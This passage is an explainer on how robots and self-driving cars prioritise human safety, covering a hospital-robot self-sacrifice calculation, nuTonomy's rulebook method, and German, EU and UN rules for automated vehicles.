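Suppose a hospital robot prevents one serious injury a year, and the hospital needs two weeks to replace it. Losing the robot would therefore cause about 0.04 extra injuries on average. If it destroys itself to reduce one patient's risk of serious injury by 1 percentage point, it prevents only 0.01 injuries on average. Even under a strict ranking, it should stay intact, as long as the ranking counts future patients. The robot should sacrifice itself only to reduce a patient's risk by more than about 4 percentage points.

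The Bristol engines could not have made this calculation, because they looked only seconds ahead. Letting a robot estimate its own future usefulness would also be risky, since a robot that overestimated it would stand by while people fell. It seems better for the designer to set the value of that usefulness for each job in advance. The value is close to zero if the hospital has a spare robot ready.

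### Rulebooks for self-driving cars

Engineers have had to write down rankings for self-driving cars, which put somebody at slight risk with almost every manoeuvre. Censi, Slutsky and colleagues (2019) described the method they used at nuTonomy, a self-driving car company, in *Liability, Ethics, and Culture-Aware Behavior Specification using Rulebooks*.

In their system, a rule is a function that gives every possible outcome a score of zero or more, where zero means full compliance. A speed rule might count the seconds the car spends above the limit. A harm rule could measure the kinetic energy a collision transfers to human bodies, so that a car that cannot avoid hitting someone still slows down as much as possible.

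A rulebook puts these rules in order of priority, but can leave some pairs unranked. Outcome *x* is at least as good as outcome *y* if, for every rule that *x* violates more than *y* does, *y* violates some higher-ranked rule more than *x* does. If every rule has its own place in the order, the ranking is strict. If two rules share a rank, the engineers can combine them with weights.

For example, when a car comes up behind a parked vehicle, it crosses the line to leave more room if clearance ranks above lane keeping. If lane keeping ranks higher, it stays in its lane and passes closer.

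In another experiment, Censi and colleagues had two vehicles suddenly appear about 12 metres ahead, one in each lane, and limited the car's braking so that it had to hit one. When all collisions counted equally, the car swerved into the opposite lane, where it had more distance to slow down before the impact. When avoiding collisions that were the car's fault ranked above avoiding others, it stayed in its lane and hit the vehicle there at a higher speed. Under such a strict ranking, the car would have a much worse crash to avoid a minor one that was its fault.

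The production software had about 15 rules. Censi and colleagues estimated that about 200 rules, in roughly a dozen priority groups, would fully cover driving in Massachusetts or Singapore. They put human safety at the top and considered the order of the other groups open to discussion. They also thought national and global regulations, written after public debate, should set the priorities for safety and liability.

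The paper's rules score outcomes, but it does not explain how to rank actions whose outcomes are uncertain. An engineer could score the *expected* energy transferred to people, but every journey has some chance of a collision. If minimizing that score had strict priority over reaching the destination, the car would never set off.

Some of the rules avoid this with a built-in limit. The clearance rule scores max(0, *C* − *l*), where *l* is the car's distance from the obstacle and *C* is the required clearance. If *C* is 1 metre, passing at 1 metre or 3 metres scores zero, so the choice between them depends on lower-ranked rules. The ranking works because the designers have decided when a risk is small enough to ignore, but the ignored risks can still add up.

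### "Highest priority" in German and European law

In 2021 Germany added requirements for driverless cars to its road traffic act. If a car cannot avoid harming one protected interest or another, it must take their importance into account and give protecting human life "the highest priority" (translation by the Library of Congress, 2021). If the choice is between human lives, the car must not weigh people by personal characteristics. The priority for human life is still in the current text of the act, which includes amendments up to May 2026 (Bundesministerium der Justiz, *Straßenverkehrsgesetz*, 1909).

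The act ranks classes of harm, with life above property, but only when some harm is unavoidable. It doesn't specify how to treat probabilities. For example, a car might have to choose between certainly denting a parked van and a manoeuvre with a one-in-a-million chance of killing a cyclist. The act doesn't make clear whether such a small chance counts as a danger to life. *How to Regulate Moral Dilemmas Involving Self-Driving Cars* likewise refers to the act's "(non-)regulation" of moral dilemmas.

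The act also ranks safety above orders, much as Asimov did. A human supervisor can tell a driverless car to make a manoeuvre, but the car must check it first. If the manoeuvre would endanger anyone, the car must refuse and stop safely.

The European Union adopted its own rules for approving fully automated vehicles in 2022, and German law accepts an EU approval in place of a national permit. Under the EU rules, a vehicle must "give the highest priority to the protection of human life" in both ordinary driving and emergencies. It must not weigh people by personal characteristics, or put the lives of people outside the vehicle below those of people inside.

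Other parts of the EU rules show that the wording is not meant as a strict ranking, which would keep every vehicle parked. The vehicle must also avoid disrupting traffic, and a footnote suggests that manufacturers could aim for no more than one death per 10 million hours of operation. At that rate, 100,000 vehicles each running 3,000 hours a year would kill about 30 people a year. Regulators accept some deaths in return for transport, which a strict ranking would not allow.

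The rules also balance risks between people. If another vehicle cuts in at a closing speed of 30 km/h, an ordinary automated car must avoid the collision when it has more than 0.94 seconds before impact. A bus with standing passengers must do so only when it has more than 1.9 seconds, because the rules assume gentler braking, since hard braking could throw the passengers to the floor.

The European Commission's latest amendment, *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/481* (2026), leaves the ranking unchanged. It adds requirements for cars that park themselves, and is a step towards approving them without the limit of 1,500 registrations a year per vehicle type. These cars may travel at no more than 30 km/h and must avoid all collisions with anyone or anything in their path. An absolute requirement is more realistic at that speed, because a car can nearly always stop in time.

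Driving law is only a partial guide to the priority rule. Damage to a car can injure the people inside, so the car's safety is much harder to separate from human safety than an e-puck's is. The German and EU clauses also concern accidents involving the vehicle itself, and do not require a car to block another vehicle's path to save a pedestrian.

International rules for fully autonomous driving are close to taking effect. A UN forum approved the first global regulations in June 2026, according to UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* (2026). A formal notice from the United Nations (2026), dated 30 July, gives countries six months to object. The draft regulation will count as adopted unless more than a fifth of the participating countries object.

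S&P Global's *UN forum adopts global safety framework for automated driving systems* reports that the new framework requires manufacturers to manage safety over a system's whole life and to use credible tests, such as simulation and track testing. The EU rules also require manufacturers to define an acceptable level of risk, taking into account any available data on accidents and on how vehicles perform with competent, careful human drivers. To apply the same standard to a rescue robot, a developer would first have to find out how often human bystanders prevent falls and how often they hurt someone who was in no danger.
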